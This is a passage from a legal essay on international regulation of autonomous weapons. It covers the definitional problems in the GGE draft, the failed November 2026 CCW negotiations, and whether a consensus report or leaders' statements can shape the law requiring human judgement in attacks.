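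Sari's example is a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, a second confirms it, software elsewhere analyses the data, and whichever launcher is nearest fires. The sensors and launchers may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the definition might cover any sensor that could supply data to such a network. States might then have to review that sensor under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, even though it is not a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

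He concedes that a wide definition is not necessarily a flaw. The error behind the Minab school strike was in a database. If a similar database fed an autonomous weapon, a review of the munition alone would miss the error. With a wide definition, though, lawyers could argue for years about where a weapon ends, and a military could use that dispute to try to avoid a rule.

The phrase about loss of life, which is absent from an earlier 2026 version quoted in a University of Exeter working paper (Sari 2026), raises a different problem. A ship's gun that shoots down a missile kills nobody, so the definition may not cover it. But the same gun could shoot down a helicopter and kill its crew, and that capability may be enough to bring it within the definition. An exemption for missile defence might be sensible, since both readings of IHL allow such guns, but the drafters did not clearly make one.

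### The November conference

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's review conference consider and endorse the elements, and that it decide by consensus how the work would continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. They wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report.

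Support for a treaty was wide and had grown quickly. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them in the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. By the middle of the conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the count as 98. The Guardian put the number above 100. The counts don't measure quite the same thing, and the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

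The talks required consensus, so the majority was not enough. The Guardian reported that they collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. According to Jurist, the United States also objected, preferring voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already governs the technology.

The conference instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Ziegler (2026) sums up the outcome in the title of a post on his site about international law in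 Switzerland, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the GGE must now draft an instrument and not just its elements. It is also close to the one the US delegate called for in September, which would run for several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. But the veto remains, and Russia or the United States can use it in 2028 to block what it refused in 2026.

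States that want a treaty sooner have other options. Panama and Stop Killer Robots point to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call for a conference on a new protocol. A group of states could also negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a total ban on anti-personnel mines did after the CCW produced only restrictions in 1996. The resulting treaty does not bind the United States, Russia or China, which never joined it. South Africa wants binding rules but warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW.

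### What a consensus report does to existing law

The September report is not a treaty, as its drafters made clear, but a non-binding text can still affect the meaning of a binding treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty. They must also take into account later practice in applying the treaty if it establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means.

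The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that such an agreement need not itself be binding and can be a decision that a conference adopts by consensus. The parties must share an understanding of the treaty and know that they do. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions of the whaling commission could help to interpret the whaling convention if members had adopted them by consensus or unanimously. But it would not treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement on interpretation.

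The September report probably cannot settle what "those who plan or decide upon an attack" means in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The most basic reason is that the Protocol and the CCW have different members. The Protocol had 175 parties in June 2025. The CCW has 128, and at least five of them (the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey) are outside the Protocol, so at least 52 parties to the Protocol had no vote on the report. A group that lacks those states, and in which the United States has a veto, cannot easily speak for the parties to the Protocol.

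The delegates' explanations are also evidence against treating the text as an agreed interpretation of the law. Portugal said on 3 September, "We are not codifying or developing new international law." France described the text as a collection of elements that might one day make up an instrument. Switzerland, which had taken the view in 2017 that only people can carry out the rules, accepted the text, but had said it would check that the text preserved existing obligations without "weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". The GGE recommended its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

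The report hardly counts as later practice under Article 31 either, because states drafting a possible new instrument are not applying Article 57. Military manuals, rules of engagement and legal reviews would be closer to such practice. If most parties to the Protocol wrote in their manuals that a person must assess each attack because Article 57 requires it, and the others accepted this, that would be much stronger evidence for that reading than anything from Geneva.

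The report may have more influence on customary law, which depends partly on what states believe the law requires and also binds states outside the Protocol. The United States took part and spoke of the "necessity" of human judgement for compliance, which a lawyer could cite against any later American claim that results alone matter. Turkey tried to limit the report's legal effect in advance. In a transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

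That statement may rule out less than Turkey wanted. If existing IHL already requires a person to make an informed decision before an attack, the report did not need to create a new standard, and Turkey is bound by the existing one to the extent that it is customary law. Supporters of the human-judgement reading can make this argument without claiming that the law requires constant control.

### What Washington and Beijing said

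In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

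These statements have political weight because of who made them, but very little legal weight. Leaders can bind their states by a public declaration if they clearly intend to, but nothing reported from Shenzhen shows that intention. Two governments also cannot interpret Additional Protocol I for all 175 parties, and of the two, only China is a party. Neither government is reported to have said that the law requires human involvement, so the statements are also weak evidence of customary law. The word "involved" is vague too, since it could describe the officer who approves a target every 20 seconds or the engineer who sets a casualty limit a year before the war.

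### Does asking for a treaty concede that the law is silent?

Governments that oppose a requirement for human judgement can argue that if IHL already contained one, about a hundred states would not want a new treaty to say so.

The inference has some support in how courts have treated other weapons. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that states had usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. It thought the treaties restricting nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban on their use but did not amount to one. On that approach, a widespread wish for a rule may indicate how the law will develop, but it does not establish that the rule already exists.

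But states also write treaties about conduct that is already unlawful. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law. Governments' reasons for wanting a treaty therefore matter more than the fact that they want one. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it wanted "legal clarity" and feared that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. A government can say this and still believe the law already requires human judgement. According to Jurist, a majority at the November conference maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. That comes closer to admitting a gap, although a law can cover a machine that its drafters never imagined.

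Supporters of a treaty are also asking for several things. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule for many states, whatever existing law requires of commanders. A government can want that ban as new law and also want a clause on human judgement that restates existing law. In September, Panama stated that the GGE's elements cannot be interpreted in a way incompatible with existing obligations.

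Russia, one of the opponents of a new treaty, argues that existing IHL is sufficient and that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with it. If both claims are true, existing law must already provide some of what the treaty's supporters want, and Russia should be able to say which rule provides it. Its answer, that each state may choose the form of control, does not identify that rule.

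Drafters could prevent some of this argument in 2027 and 2028 by choosing their verbs carefully. If the parties to a new instrument "reaffirm" that a person must judge each attack, they will strengthen the case that Article 57 always required this, and states that never join will find the duty harder to ignore. If the parties instead "undertake" to ensure that a person judges each attack, the duty will look new, and states that never join can say it does not bind them.
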